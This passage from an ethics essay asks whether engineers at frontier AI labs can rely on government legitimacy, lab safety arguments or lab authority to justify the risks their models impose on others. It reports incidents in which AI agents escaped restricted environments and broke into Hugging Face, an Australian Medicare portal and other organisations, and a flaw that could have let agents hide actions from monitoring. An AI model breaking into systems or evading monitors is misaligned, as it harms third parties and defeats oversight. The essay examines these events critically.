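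Anthropic sued in two courts because the department had used two statutes. On August 27 Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, ruled for the company. In the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) she called the government's record "slim", and Kelley (2026), in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*, reported that she found the designation was unlawful retaliation. On September 25 the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the judges didn't dispute that Anthropic had acted without bad motives. The majority held that the second statute doesn't require bad motives, while the dissenting judge thought it does.

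Steptoe adds that the majority relied partly on evidence that Anthropic had said a potential operation would violate Claude's terms of use. This evidence is hard to reconcile with Amodei's statement that the company had never objected to particular military operations.

Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case on October 13, and the government opposed the request on November 18 (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026) thinks the court will probably agree to rehear it (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*). On November 20 Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, told CNBC that Anthropic was still "definitely" a risk, according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). He said its terms rule out battlefield management and weapons development, which is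 much broader than the two exceptions Amodei had described.

### What a government's legitimacy lends to a supplier

Suppose the US government is legitimate and an engineer at one of these labs improves a model that the army uses to plan supply routes. She can reasonably leave it to the government to decide whether a particular operation is wise, because she knows little about it, while elected officials are responsible for the decision and answer to voters. If Estlund is right that a soldier may rely on an honest political process, it would be odd if someone who improves route-planning software could not.

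But the government orders the soldier to act, while it only offers to buy from the engineer's company, and an offer creates no duty to sell. Amodei and Thayer both accept that a company may turn down the department's business, though they disagree about nearly everything else. The department did threaten to use the Defense Production Act to force Anthropic to remove its safeguards, and a lawful order of that kind would have brought the company closer to the soldier's position. Without such an order, the government can at most permit the engineer to help, and the lab is responsible for choosing to supply the model.

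That permission can extend only to what the government itself may rightly do, and calling an act "lawful" doesn't settle that. Opening a stranger's abandoned diary, for example, may be legal and still be wrong. Amodei was complaining about this gap between law and morality when he gave the example of purchased location records.

OpenAI's contract, as first published, barred the model from independently directing autonomous weapons wherever law, regulation or department policy requires human control. The department writes its own policy, so on that clause alone it could loosen the restriction by changing the policy. OpenAI answers that the contract refers to the rules as they stand today, and that models available only through the cloud couldn't power fully autonomous weapons anyway. On March 2 the parties added a ban on deliberately tracking Americans, including with commercially acquired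 data, which addressed the gap Amodei had identified. So a supplier can sometimes get a legitimate government to accept stricter limits than the law requires, and its staff can't assume that the law already contains every limit they want.

It also matters who speaks for the state. Applbaum argues that officials considering dissent should ask whether whoever instructs them has jurisdiction over the matter and is acting for legitimate reasons. The department plainly has jurisdiction over military operations. But Hegseth's demand was a procurement policy, not an act of Congress, and Lin concluded that one of his designations was retaliation for Anthropic's public statements. An engineer who thinks well of American democracy may still doubt that every demand from a cabinet secretary carries its authority. The Washington ruling doesn't remove that doubt, because a court can find that a secretary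 may exclude a supplier without judging whether the uses he wanted would be right.

Builders may also know things that the government doesn't, such as how often a model mistakes a bus for a truck full of soldiers. The government needs that error rate to decide how much of the risk to accept. An engineer who hides or understates it to keep the contract can't then rely on the government's judgment, because she kept the government from knowing the real risk.

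The dispute makes it harder to say that builders leave military use entirely to others. In *Where things stand with the Department of War* (2026), Amodei repeated that operational decisions belong to the military, but he distinguished them from "high-level usage areas", on which his company had taken a stand. OpenAI also set limits, and its engineers work alongside the people who use its models. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate its government model after deployment, but the appeals court found it sufficient that the company had trained the model and could in theory push updates to it. The court was ruling on security risks, not moral responsibility. Still, if training can determine what a model will refuse to do in a war, the people who train it have already made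 some of the decisions about its use.

Foreigners affected by the government's actions are also in the position of Renzo's people across the border. The government's authority over its own citizens gives these foreigners little reason to accept what it does to them.

Even a perfectly legitimate army can justify only its own use of the model. If a locksmith designs a master key for the police and also sells copies in his shop, a warrant may justify the officers in opening a suspect's door and the locksmith in making their key, but not in selling a copy to a burglar. The engineer's training run may produce one model that the army uses to plan supply routes, her lab uses for research and a criminal uses against hospitals. The government's standing as a customer doesn't justify the danger to the hospitals. Either her lab must be entitled to impose that danger, or a public authority must have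 examined it and decided to allow it.

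## Whether frontier labs are justified

If no public authority has approved the danger to the hospitals, the engineer has to rely on the justification for her lab. She might argue that the world is better off with the lab than without it. That wouldn't give the lab authority over the patients, but it would help justify the lab. On the balancing and filtering models, her role carries more weight when the lab is better justified.

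Anthropic defends its work at the frontier in *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which sets out the values it wants its model Claude to have. The company acknowledges that its position is peculiar, since it builds a technology that it thinks may be among the most dangerous in history. It calls this a "calculated bet". If powerful AI is "coming regardless", it argues, it is better to have safety-focused labs at the frontier than developers who care less about safety.

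The argument has several premises.

1. Powerful AI is coming whether or not this lab builds it.
2. It will be less dangerous if careful developers are at the frontier.
3. This lab is careful and will stay careful under commercial pressure.
4. By joining the race, the lab adds less danger than its care removes.
5. So the world is safer with the lab than without it.

Premise 1 resembles the claim that someone else would do it anyway, which Applbaum calls "No Difference". The conclusion is closer to the stronger claim that someone else would do worse, which he calls "Self-Defeat". Even that claim may not satisfy everyone. A getaway driver who took the place of a drunk one can tell pedestrians that they are safer with him driving, but he has no such defense to offer the bank, which is robbed either way.

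Askell and colleagues also concede that "a wiser and more coordinated civilization" would probably develop AI with more caution and less commercial pressure. They say that a "non-ideal environment" of competition, limited time and immature science shapes what Anthropic does, but they add, "We take full responsibility for our actions regardless." So the company has to show that its choice is right in the circumstances, and it also has a reason to improve them. A surgeon who operates without anesthetic because the hospital has run out may be doing the right thing, but she should also be trying to get more.

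### The good that AI does

A lab can also point to the benefits of its technology. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) predicts that AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years. He writes that his father died of a disease a few years before a cure arrived. A lab that brought such a cure forward by even one year would save people who would otherwise have died waiting for it.

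The documented results so far are more modest than the forecasts. AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind program that predicts the shapes of proteins, earned two of its developers a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. But AlphaFold is specialized, so its success is a better argument for building more specialized programs than for general-purpose models that can also break into hospital computer systems.

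Frontier models have at least helped to fix some software. In October 2026 OpenAI disclosed a flaw in Brotli, a widely used data compression tool, that could have let attackers run their own code on other people's systems. Updated versions of Brotli have since been released, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Hospitals use web software, so their patients may be slightly safer. OpenAI found the flaw while its AI agents were trying to break out of their restricted environments, so the benefit came from the same skills that make the agents dangerous.

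The case from benefits is hard to combine with premise 1. If powerful AI is coming regardless, so are most of its benefits. The lab can take credit only for benefits that arrive sooner because of it, or that its rivals would never have produced. If it says that cures will arrive sooner, it admits to speeding up the field, which also brings the dangers sooner.

Suppose a lab brings cures forward by one year, which saves 5 million lives, but loses a year of safety research, which raises the chance of a catastrophe by one percentage point. If the catastrophe would kill 800 million people, the expected loss is 0.01 × 800 million, or 8 million lives, so the lab does more harm than good. That would change if the cures saved 20 million lives. Benefits on the scale Amodei predicts could therefore justify a lot of risk, but so far they are only predictions.

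### Whether AI is coming anyway

Premise 1 looks true of any single lab. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists break-ins at outside organizations by models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, all disclosed between July and September 2026. If any one of these companies had closed at the start of the year, the other three would still have had models that could carry out such break-ins.

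Even if AI is coming whatever any one lab does, it doesn't follow that it is coming whatever all the labs do together. Suppose four boats are overfishing a bay. Each captain can truthfully say that the fish will disappear even if he stays in port, because the other three will catch them, but the fish would survive if all four stayed in port. Premise 1 may therefore help to justify one lab's decision to take part, given what the others are doing, but it can't justify the industry as a whole or a decision the labs made together.

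In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He fears that authoritarian states would build AI first, and a deal among four American companies wouldn't prevent that. But he wants governments and labs to slow the pace together. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that hours after he published the essay on November 30, Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, proposed flexible limits on how much smarter than humans an AI may become. These proposals don't bind anyone yet, but they suggest the leaders of both labs think people can still influence how fast AI develops.

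Amodei also calls stopping undesirable. If it would be undesirable even if it were feasible, then he isn't relying only on inevitability. His argument also depends on the benefits being large enough and on his claim that developers who make the right choices can make the risks "very small". He adds that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed it could build AI safely.

### Whether another lab speeds up the race

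Even if powerful AI is certain to arrive, one more company working on it may bring it years earlier. Amodei wrote in September that an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk, if developers used it for alignment, the work of making AI systems behave as people intend. By the same reasoning, a lab whose entry made those capabilities arrive a year or two sooner may have greatly increased the risk.

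He could answer that extra time was less valuable in the past. He thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense, because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous ones. He compares studying them to experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. If he is right, a lab that sped up progress then merely gave safety researchers something useful to study sooner. But legislators could have used the extra years to write laws, and hospitals could have used them to replace old software, without needing a dangerous model to get started.

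Amodei's main defense is that a lab at the frontier changes how its rivals behave. He calls this a "Race to the Top". When recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, for example, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He says those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice after a few such conversations. On this account, a careful lab can make careless rivals more careful, so it doesn't have to build powerful AI before they do.

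Amodei admits that the strategy works best for the leading company but that "being ahead also accelerates the field". The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Anthropic therefore pushes its rivals to race toward both safer practices and superintelligence. He considers this a bad trade, because he thinks that even Anthropic's practices are woefully inadequate and because, as Amodei concedes, a company can still set an example from second place.

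A defender could point out that companies probably don't copy a competitor whose products are years out of date, but this is only a reason for a careful lab to stay close to the frontier, not to lead. Anthropic has begun to reduce its contribution to the race slightly. According to the Tech Trenches blog post *Same Song, New Ticker*, after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using it for research that would make future models more capable. Safety research is exempt, and Anthropic decides which research qualifies.

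### Whether a careful lab stays careful

A lab can use this argument only if it is more careful than the companies that would otherwise be at the frontier. Every lab may believe it is more careful than the others, but they can't all be right. The lab also has to stay more careful even when caution would cost it a lot of money.

Anthropic has already changed its promises under competitive pressure. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the company's first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in 2023, set out capability levels and committed it to pause if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes Anthropic as saying the policy "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safety falls behind.

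On February 24, 2026, Anthropic replaced the policy and dropped this pledge. One executive said it didn't make sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

The July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) argues that if one developer stopped while its rivals pressed on without strong safeguards, the least careful of them would determine how fast the field moved, and the more careful ones could no longer do safety research. The company acknowledges that this situation "has not yet arisen". It therefore gave up the promise because of pressure it expected, before it had to choose between keeping it and falling behind.

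The reasoning has some merit, since a careful lab that nobody pays attention to can't do much good. But the promises that replaced the pledge don't apply when a careless rival is close behind, which is the situation that is meant to make a careful lab valuable. They cover models that could replace all of Anthropic's researchers or dramatically speed up AI progress. Anthropic promises to delay such models as needed if it has a significant lead, or until it matches its competitors' precautions if all of them have strong ones. In other cases, it says it would "strongly consider" pausing, which is a much weaker commitment.

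The events of the summer showed how labs behave when their precautions fail. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, which had no part in the test they were taking. Hugging Face detected the intrusion into its data processing systems, and about a week later OpenAI announced that its models were responsible. Amodei says that nobody was hurt and that the economic damage was minimal, but he worries that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm of agents with similar faults could take over the entire internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

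OpenAI responded by pausing frontier training in August and shifting resources to safety, as the journalist Alex Heath reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026). It also began reviewing what its agents had done, and by late October it had told more than 100 organizations about unauthorized activity linked to them.

In September another OpenAI research model gained internet access it wasn't supposed to have. The company again stopped training its most capable models, this time for 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. KTVU reports that OpenAI also halted the rollout of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, at the end of the month after its researchers raised safety concerns.

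The decision about GPT-6.1 Astra is the best evidence in OpenAI's favor, because the company gave up a product it had planned to sell. The training pauses are weaker evidence, since they were responses to escapes that had already happened and the second was short. Three weeks after the second pause ended, the safety evaluators METR and Redwood Research reported that a review earlier in the year had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal system, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had patched every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but The Straits Times reports that the evaluators had not verified the fixes.

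Anthropic had similar failures. In July it reported that its models had broken into three organizations. Its staff had found the break-ins by reviewing 141,000 test runs. Google's Gemini had broken into three companies in May, but Google disclosed this only in September, after the *Wall Street Journal* asked about it. These numbers can't be used to rank the labs, because a lab that searches harder will find more break-ins. How the cases became public is more informative, because a lab that looks for its own failures and publishes them is more careful in at least one respect than a lab that discloses them only after a reporter asks.

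In November Anthropic voluntarily delayed pre-training its next model until at least January (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*), though in February it had refused to promise such a delay. Pre-training is the long and expensive stage in which a model acquires its basic abilities. Amodei said that no incident had caused the delay and that the company wanted better security and alignment before it began. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that the company also paused the general release of new frontier models. Anthropic moved dozens of engineers to safety work, and more than 100 other employees are to follow.

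This weakens the company's stated reason for dropping the pledge. If pausing alone only lets careless rivals get ahead, Anthropic shouldn't have delayed alone. It evidently thought it could delay for at least six weeks without that happening, and perhaps longer, since Amodei said he would extend the delay if security hadn't improved enough by January. A longer pause might still let rivals get ahead, as the company feared in February.

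*Same Song, New Ticker* gives Anthropic little credit for the delay, since nobody outside the company saw the original schedule and Anthropic alone decides when its safety work is good enough to continue. Anthropic also released two new models on November 9, ten days before its shares began trading. The piece does accept that the delay is real, because Anthropic had already disclosed it to investors in its prospectus, where a false statement could bring legal trouble. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that Amodei presents all these measures as experiments, not permanent commitments.

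In 2026 both companies gave up something for safety, but both remained free to stop. It may become harder for Anthropic to be careful now that it has raised $81 billion from investors who expect a return. Askell and colleagues had already called commercial success "central to our mission", because it pays for research on frontier models and gives the company influence over the industry. That may well be true, but a lab that needs revenue to do good will be tempted to decide that its next profitable model is safe enough.

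### An example with numbers

Suppose the chance of an AI catastrophe is 10 percent without a certain lab. The lab's safety research and its good influence on rivals would reduce this to 8 percent. But its entry also makes everyone hurry, which adds 1 percentage point and brings the chance to 9 percent. On these invented numbers, the lab makes the world 1 point safer, so the argument's conclusion is true.

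Changing either estimate can reverse this result. If the extra hurry adds 3 points instead of 1, the risk with the lab is 11 percent, and the world would be safer without it. The same is true if the hurry adds 1 point but the lab's care removes only half a point, as someone who shares thezvi's low opinion of current practices might think. The risk is then 10.5 percent. Nobody can measure either effect directly, because nobody can observe a world without the lab. The people who know most about the lab also tend to work there, which gives them a reason to prefer estimates that favor it.

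The lab might also stop being careful. Suppose its care removes 2 points of risk if it lasts and nothing if it doesn't, while the hurry adds 1 point either way. If *p* is the probability that the care lasts, the lab changes the expected risk by 1 − 2*p* points, so it makes the world safer only if *p* is above one half. At 70 percent, the lab lowers the risk by 0.4 points, and at 40 percent it raises the risk by 0.2. The February revision is a reason to lower one's estimate of *p*, and the November delay is a reason to raise it, but neither is strong enough to show whether *p* is above one half.

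This doesn't show that careful labs are unjustified. People who have looked at the evidence can reasonably disagree about whether a particular lab reduces the risk. Askell and colleagues accept that many "good, wise, and reasonable" people disagree with Anthropic's strategy. But a justification that depends on such uncertain estimates is much closer to Luban's weak defense of civil courts than to his strong defense of criminal ones, so it can't excuse much serious harm.

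### From the lab to the engineer's task

Even if the 1-point gain is real, it only shows that the lab is better than no lab. Some of its projects may still make the world more dangerous. Suppose the model the engineer is training raises the risk by 0.3 points, while everything else the lab does lowers it by 1.3. The lab still makes the world 1 point safer, but cancelling her project would increase that to 1.3. The concern for safety that justifies the lab is then also a reason to cancel her project.

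Her managers might answer that her model pays for the safety research. If cancelling it would shrink that research enough to raise the risk by more than 0.3 points, they would have a good reason to continue. But they need to show this for her model in particular. A charity can defend its polluting factory by pointing to the wells it has dug only if it needed the factory's profits to dig them and had no cleaner way to raise the money. OpenAI halted GPT-6.1 Astra and is still in business, so a large lab can sometimes do without a model it had planned to sell.

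The total also doesn't show who bears the danger. Applbaum favors the view that morally justifying a burden means giving each person who bears it a reason she would accept if she were reasonable, and he thinks good overall consequences are seldom reason enough. He allows that such a reason could exist if a strict rule against harming people would defeat its own purpose. A hospital patient might accept the lab for this reason, because it lowers her own chance of dying in a catastrophe from 10 to 9 percent.

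But suppose the new model also raises the chance that criminals will shut down the patient's hospital from 1 percent to 3 percent, and the lab could avoid this by waiting two months for better safeguards. The patient could be glad that the lab exists and still object to releasing the model the engineer is training.

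## Whether frontier labs have the authority to decide for others

The patient could object to the release even if the lab had judged the danger correctly. A man may know better than his neighbor how much insurance the neighbor needs, but the neighbor still gets to decide. Similarly, the patient can question the lab's legitimacy by asking why a company she has never dealt with should decide how exposed her hospital is to criminals. Legitimacy is harder to judge for a company than for a government, because philosophers mostly developed their ideas about it for institutions that pass laws and collect taxes.

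### What legitimacy means for a company

Adams's *Institutional Legitimacy* defines a legitimate institution, whether a state, club, temple or business, as one with a right to function without coercive interference. People disagree about which institutions are worth having, and if everyone could shut down the ones they disliked, few would last long enough to do any good. People therefore need a modest standard for deciding which ones to leave alone. On this account, an institution usually starts out with this right, because its members are only exercising their freedom to associate. It loses the right if it violates other people's rights badly enough, or culpably risks doing so.

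Adams thinks the mob and the Ku Klux Klan have lost the right because they use violence, and that the Klan was illegitimate even when it was legal. A golf club with racist membership rules and a company that makes ultraviolent films both keep the right, though people may protest against them. An institution that is uniquely necessary for something morally mandatory also has more leeway to do wrong than one whose purpose is optional.

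A frontier lab starts out with this right too, since its staff chose to work there and most of what they do harms nobody. Adams thinks institutions need room to make mistakes and reform, so a lab wouldn't lose the right over one accident. But a lab has less leeway than a state, because no single lab is necessary for curing diseases or anything else that is morally mandatory. Suppose a lab's agents kept breaking into other people's computers because its managers wouldn't pay for better containment. The lab would be culpably risking other people's rights, and if this went on long enough, a government could justifiably shut it down.

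Legitimacy of this kind doesn't help the engineer much, because the right Adams describes protects an institution from interference but doesn't make everything its staff do permissible. The golf club's secretary acts wrongly when he turns away an applicant because of her race, even though nobody may forcibly break up the club's meetings. If the institutional condition required only this right, nearly every employer would meet it.

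The engineer needs her lab to have something closer to the legitimacy Applbaum describes in "Legitimacy without the Duty to Obey" (2010). He argues that legitimacy is a moral power, an ability to change people's moral standing toward one another. For example, a bailiff who takes a debtor's car is stealing it unless a court has ordered him to take it. On Applbaum's view, a legitimate court's order can make this difference even if the debtor has no moral duty to hand over the keys. If the lab had such a power over the patients, its decision to release the model could remove a complaint they would otherwise have against the engineer. If it doesn't, the release committee's vote doesn't change their complaint.

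A company has no obvious way to get this power over strangers who have signed nothing. Still, some institutions seem to have a claim to make decisions that affect people who never voted for them. Buchanan and Keohane (2006), in *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions*, discuss bodies such as the World Trade Organization and the UN Security Council. They deny that the consent of states is enough to make these bodies legitimate, since many states abuse their own citizens, and they think a worldwide democracy isn't feasible. They propose three criteria instead:

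- **Minimal moral acceptability.** The institution must not persist in serious injustices, especially violations of the least controversial human rights, such as the right to physical security.
- **Comparative benefit.** It must provide benefits that people couldn't otherwise get, and its legitimacy is in doubt if a feasible alternative would provide much greater ones.
- **Integrity.** Its conduct must not differ egregiously from its own procedures and stated goals.

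An institution has a stronger claim to legitimacy the more of these criteria it meets and the more fully it meets them. But outsiders often can't tell whether it meets them, so Buchanan and Keohane also require accountability and transparency. Accountability involves standards, information about whether the institution meets them, and a way to penalize it if it doesn't. The institution must also be accountable to the right people. The World Bank, for example, has long been highly accountable, but mainly to its biggest donors. Outsiders should be able to learn enough to challenge even the choice of whom the institution answers to. If it persistently withholds the information they need to judge it, they may presume it is illegitimate.

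The standard was meant for bodies that make rules for states, which labs don't do. But Keohane later adapted it to places without a strong government or a genuine democratic public, so it isn't tied to one kind of institution. Labs are also new, affect people in many countries and pursue goals that people disagree about. A lab that does badly by this standard has a poor claim to decide for anyone, and even one that does well has to explain how it came to be making a decision about other people's hospitals.

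Askell and colleagues give Claude similar questions for judging whether someone is gaining or using power legitimately: whether the process is widely recognized as fair, whether the power remains subject to meaningful checks, and whether the people who hold it are open about what they do. They want Claude to refuse to help anyone, including Anthropic, concentrate power illegitimately. They were mainly thinking of extreme power, not software sales. But if Anthropic wants Claude to use these questions to judge others, it has little ground to object when outsiders use them to judge Anthropic.

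### Who authorized the risk

A lab's directors get their authority from its shareholders and the law under which it is incorporated. That authority allows them to hire people and spend the company's money, but not to decide how safe somebody else's hospital should be for its patients. OpenAI and Anthropic are both public benefit corporations, whose directors must consider the public good as well as profit. That duty may lead them to treat the patients better, but it doesn't give the patients a say in the decision.

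Legislatures could authorize some of the risk, and a few have started to regulate it. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. They require developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce serious risks and to report serious incidents. The Commission can demand information, evaluate a model, order a company to withdraw it from the European market, and impose large fines. Since January 2026, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act has required the largest developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks and to report critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, will set a 72-hour deadline for reporting such incidents.

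None of these laws requires an official to approve a model before its release. California's law requires a lab to publish a safety plan, but the lab can comply even if nobody acting for the patients has judged the remaining danger acceptable.

The European rules can help the engineer more. If the Commission examined her model, saw the test results that worry her and decided to leave the model on the market, she could tell a patient in Lyon that a public authority had considered the danger. Even a careful review by the Commission would do much less to justify the risk to a patient in Nairobi. Buchanan and Keohane warn that democratic governments tend to disregard the interests of foreigners.

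In September 2026, leaders of six technology companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed an accord at the White House promising internal controls and outside auditors. The accord is voluntary, and nobody can enforce it in court. It may improve the companies' behavior, but it can't authorize them to endanger anyone, just as promising to be careful with someone's property doesn't give a person permission to use it.

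*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes something closer to authorization, in which the government would license private bodies to certify developers that choose to take part. Developers that met a heightened standard of care would get protection from lawsuits over their customers' misuse of their models. Ball prefers several competing certifiers to a central government regulator, which he thinks would adapt too slowly, and he wants safeguards to stop certifiers from competing by being lax. He also wants oversight to cover whole companies rather than individual models, which change almost weekly.

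An engineer at a certified lab could truthfully say that a body acting under public law had checked the lab's precautions. But the lab's reward for certification might include protection from lawsuits. If criminals then used the model to shut down a hospital, its patients couldn't sue the lab, and would lose one of their few ways to object. They could still be better off overall if certification prevented enough attacks. A lab couldn't reasonably accept that trade-off on their behalf, but a legislature that represents them could.

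### Who can overrule the lab

Both companies have given some people power over management that ordinary shareholders don't have. OpenAI's nonprofit foundation appoints the company's directors and can remove them. When the company restructured in October 2025, it agreed with Delaware's attorney general that the foundation's safety committee could halt a release, and that on safety matters the directors would consider only OpenAI's mission, not its shareholders' profits. But the foundation also received about a quarter of the company in the restructuring, so it gains when a model sells well.

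Anthropic has a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company. Anthropic designed the trust to elect a majority of the company's directors over time. In its 2023 description of the trust, Anthropic said a large enough supermajority of shareholders could change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent.

These arrangements may well make the labs more careful, but the patients have no more influence over the foundation or the trust than over the release committee. A formal power to overrule managers may also be hard to use effectively. In November 2023 the directors of OpenAI's nonprofit used their legal power to dismiss Altman, but he was back within a week, after nearly all the staff threatened to leave.

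In *Who Can Say No?*, Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) argue that a power to stop something is only a claim until someone has used or tested it. They think someone is in control only if identifiable people can detect a serious problem, challenge the decision and intervene in time, and must answer for it if they don't. They ask labs to say publicly who inside the company can stop a training run or a release, and who outside it can act if they disagree.

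In his September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei committed Anthropic to giving third-party evaluators permanent access like that of employees, citing bank supervision as a model. Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Evaluators inside a lab could learn things that nobody can find out by testing a finished model, such as that a safety team had asked for another month and managers had refused.

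Rosenbacke and colleagues point out that bank supervisors have more than access. Their pay doesn't depend on the bank's goodwill. They can escalate from a question to a warning to an order, in a sequence everyone knows in advance, and they can eventually act, for example by freezing a product or blocking a dividend. An evaluator who has only a desk at the lab and a right to publish can do none of this. As of October, Rosenbacke and colleagues could find no lab that had said who outside it could stop anything.

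Under one proposal, labs would pay into a common fund for supervisors, who could halt a short list of actions, such as starting very large training runs or letting autonomous agents operate outside a restricted environment. The power would begin as a contract and later become law. The proposal's supporters admit that powers are useless if nobody uses them. Switzerland's financial regulator had broad powers over Credit Suisse and had expressed concerns about the bank for years, but it never used its strongest powers, and the bank collapsed over a weekend in 2023.

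A supervisor who could stop a release would protect the patients much better than one who could only write about it. But a contract between the lab and a supervisor wouldn't give either of them authority over the patients. If two homeowners agree on how much smoke one may produce and that the other will enforce the limit, the family downwind can still object that nobody asked them. The contract might still be a good start. As Rosenbacke and colleagues note, New York's banks supervised one another by agreement before legislation replaced that arrangement.

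### What outsiders can learn and how they can object

An Australian case from 2026 shows how well a lab answers to outsiders when no law requires it to. Early on June 19, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending hacked into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. OpenAI was running the agent internally, without the usual safeguards of its public models. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament.

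The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from another government health agency. It then broke into the Medicare portal, where it read parts of internal program files and created a small test file on the server. OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach internally by August 12, after a review that covered billions of agent runs. On September 10 the company emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, at an address meant for security tips from the public. That was at least 29 days after OpenAI recorded the breach and 83 days after the breach itself.

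Nobody at the agency noticed OpenAI's email about the breach until the following afternoon. According to Information Age, the prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute didn't hear about the breach until nine days after OpenAI sent the email. When Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the breach later that month, he said he was deeply disappointed by OpenAI's delay, but that investigators would also ask why the government's own systems had missed the intrusion (Cyprus Mail, *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal*, 2026).

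The damage seems to have been small. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records. According to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*, the portal held no patient records, and the non-public material included aggregate statistics and the names of internal files. The limited damage makes the delay more worrying, because a company has more reason to keep quiet about a serious breach than about a minor one.

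According to ITPro, OpenAI attributed its delay in reporting the breach to "validating and investigating the facts". Some checking was reasonable, since a company that reviews billions of runs could overwhelm governments with false alarms. But it could have sent a preliminary warning while it checked, so that the agency could start looking for the flaw. Emailing a public inbox is also hard to defend, because the company had access to senior ministers. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* says that Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, had met Altman about a week before the email, though Altman may not have known about the breach by then.

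OpenAI did poorly by Buchanan and Keohane's account of accountability. Computertrends' *Austrálie zpřísňuje dohled nad umělou inteligencí po průniku agenta OpenAI* explains that companies were free to decide whether to disclose such incidents, so OpenAI had no clear standard to meet. The information came late. OpenAI is also not expected to face a penalty. HeadTopics reports that the federal police had opened no investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime.

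OpenAI did answer to Australians in some ways. It found the breach itself, disclosed it without a legal duty to do so, and offered to brief the agency's security staff. White reports in *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach* that Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, apologized to members of parliament in October and described new safeguards. Computertrends reports that OpenAI and Anthropic also told parliament they would welcome a law requiring them to report break-ins by their agents. This counts in OpenAI's favor, but Australia had to rely on the company's goodwill.

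On November 10 Albanese's government accepted all 18 recommendations of a review into the OpenAI Medicare breach. It plans a regulator that could evaluate models and impose penalties, and it is considering a criminal offense for companies that fail to prevent their models from causing certain harms. But under the recommendation on incident reporting, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026), the government only has to "consider" making reporting mandatory. The government also kept the review's findings secret, and Australians learned many of the details only because Senator Fatima Payman asked for the documents.

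In early December, Australia still had no such law in force, and plans to introduce AI legislation in 2027. Laws elsewhere may not make up for this. California's definition of a critical safety incident mostly concerns deaths, injuries and increased catastrophic risk, so it might not cover a break-in that exposed some file names.

A duty to report quickly wouldn't be enough if labs were slow to understand what their agents were doing, because a lab can't report what it hasn't found out. According to Rosenbacke and colleagues, OpenAI's engineers noticed some unauthorized traffic in May, before the Hugging Face attack, but didn't grasp its wider significance until an audit in July. Someone therefore has to decide how much checking a lab must do before it starts a more dangerous experiment, and at present the lab usually makes that decision itself.

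Australians could at least complain after the breach, but the engineer's patients need a way to object before the release, while an objection could still prevent an attack. Buchanan and Keohane suggest borrowing from administrative law, where an agency publishes a proposed rule and invites comments before adopting it. A lab might similarly describe its next model's risks and ask hospitals to respond. Publishing a detailed account of how the model attacks hospitals would help attackers, but the lab could show the test results to hospital security staff in confidence. Rosenbacke and colleagues note that Microsoft's AI division has already invited six weeks of public comment on a draft code of conduct for its models. That gives people a say in how the models should behave, but not in whether to release them.

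### Whether a company needs a mandate

A defender of the labs could say that all this confuses a company with a government. A lawful company may make kitchen knives without a mandate from the people who might be stabbed with them, or authority over them. Almost every product puts someone at risk, and if everyone at risk had to agree first, no one could sell a truck or a bottle of bleach. The lab is selling software, not giving the patients orders, and it has the right to function that Adams describes.

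Labs need no public mandate for most of what they do, such as setting prices, hiring researchers or making a chatbot more polite. The question of authority arises because some of their decisions impose a grave risk on people who can't refuse it. For example, a patient who needs surgery can't choose a hospital that is immune to AI-assisted attacks.

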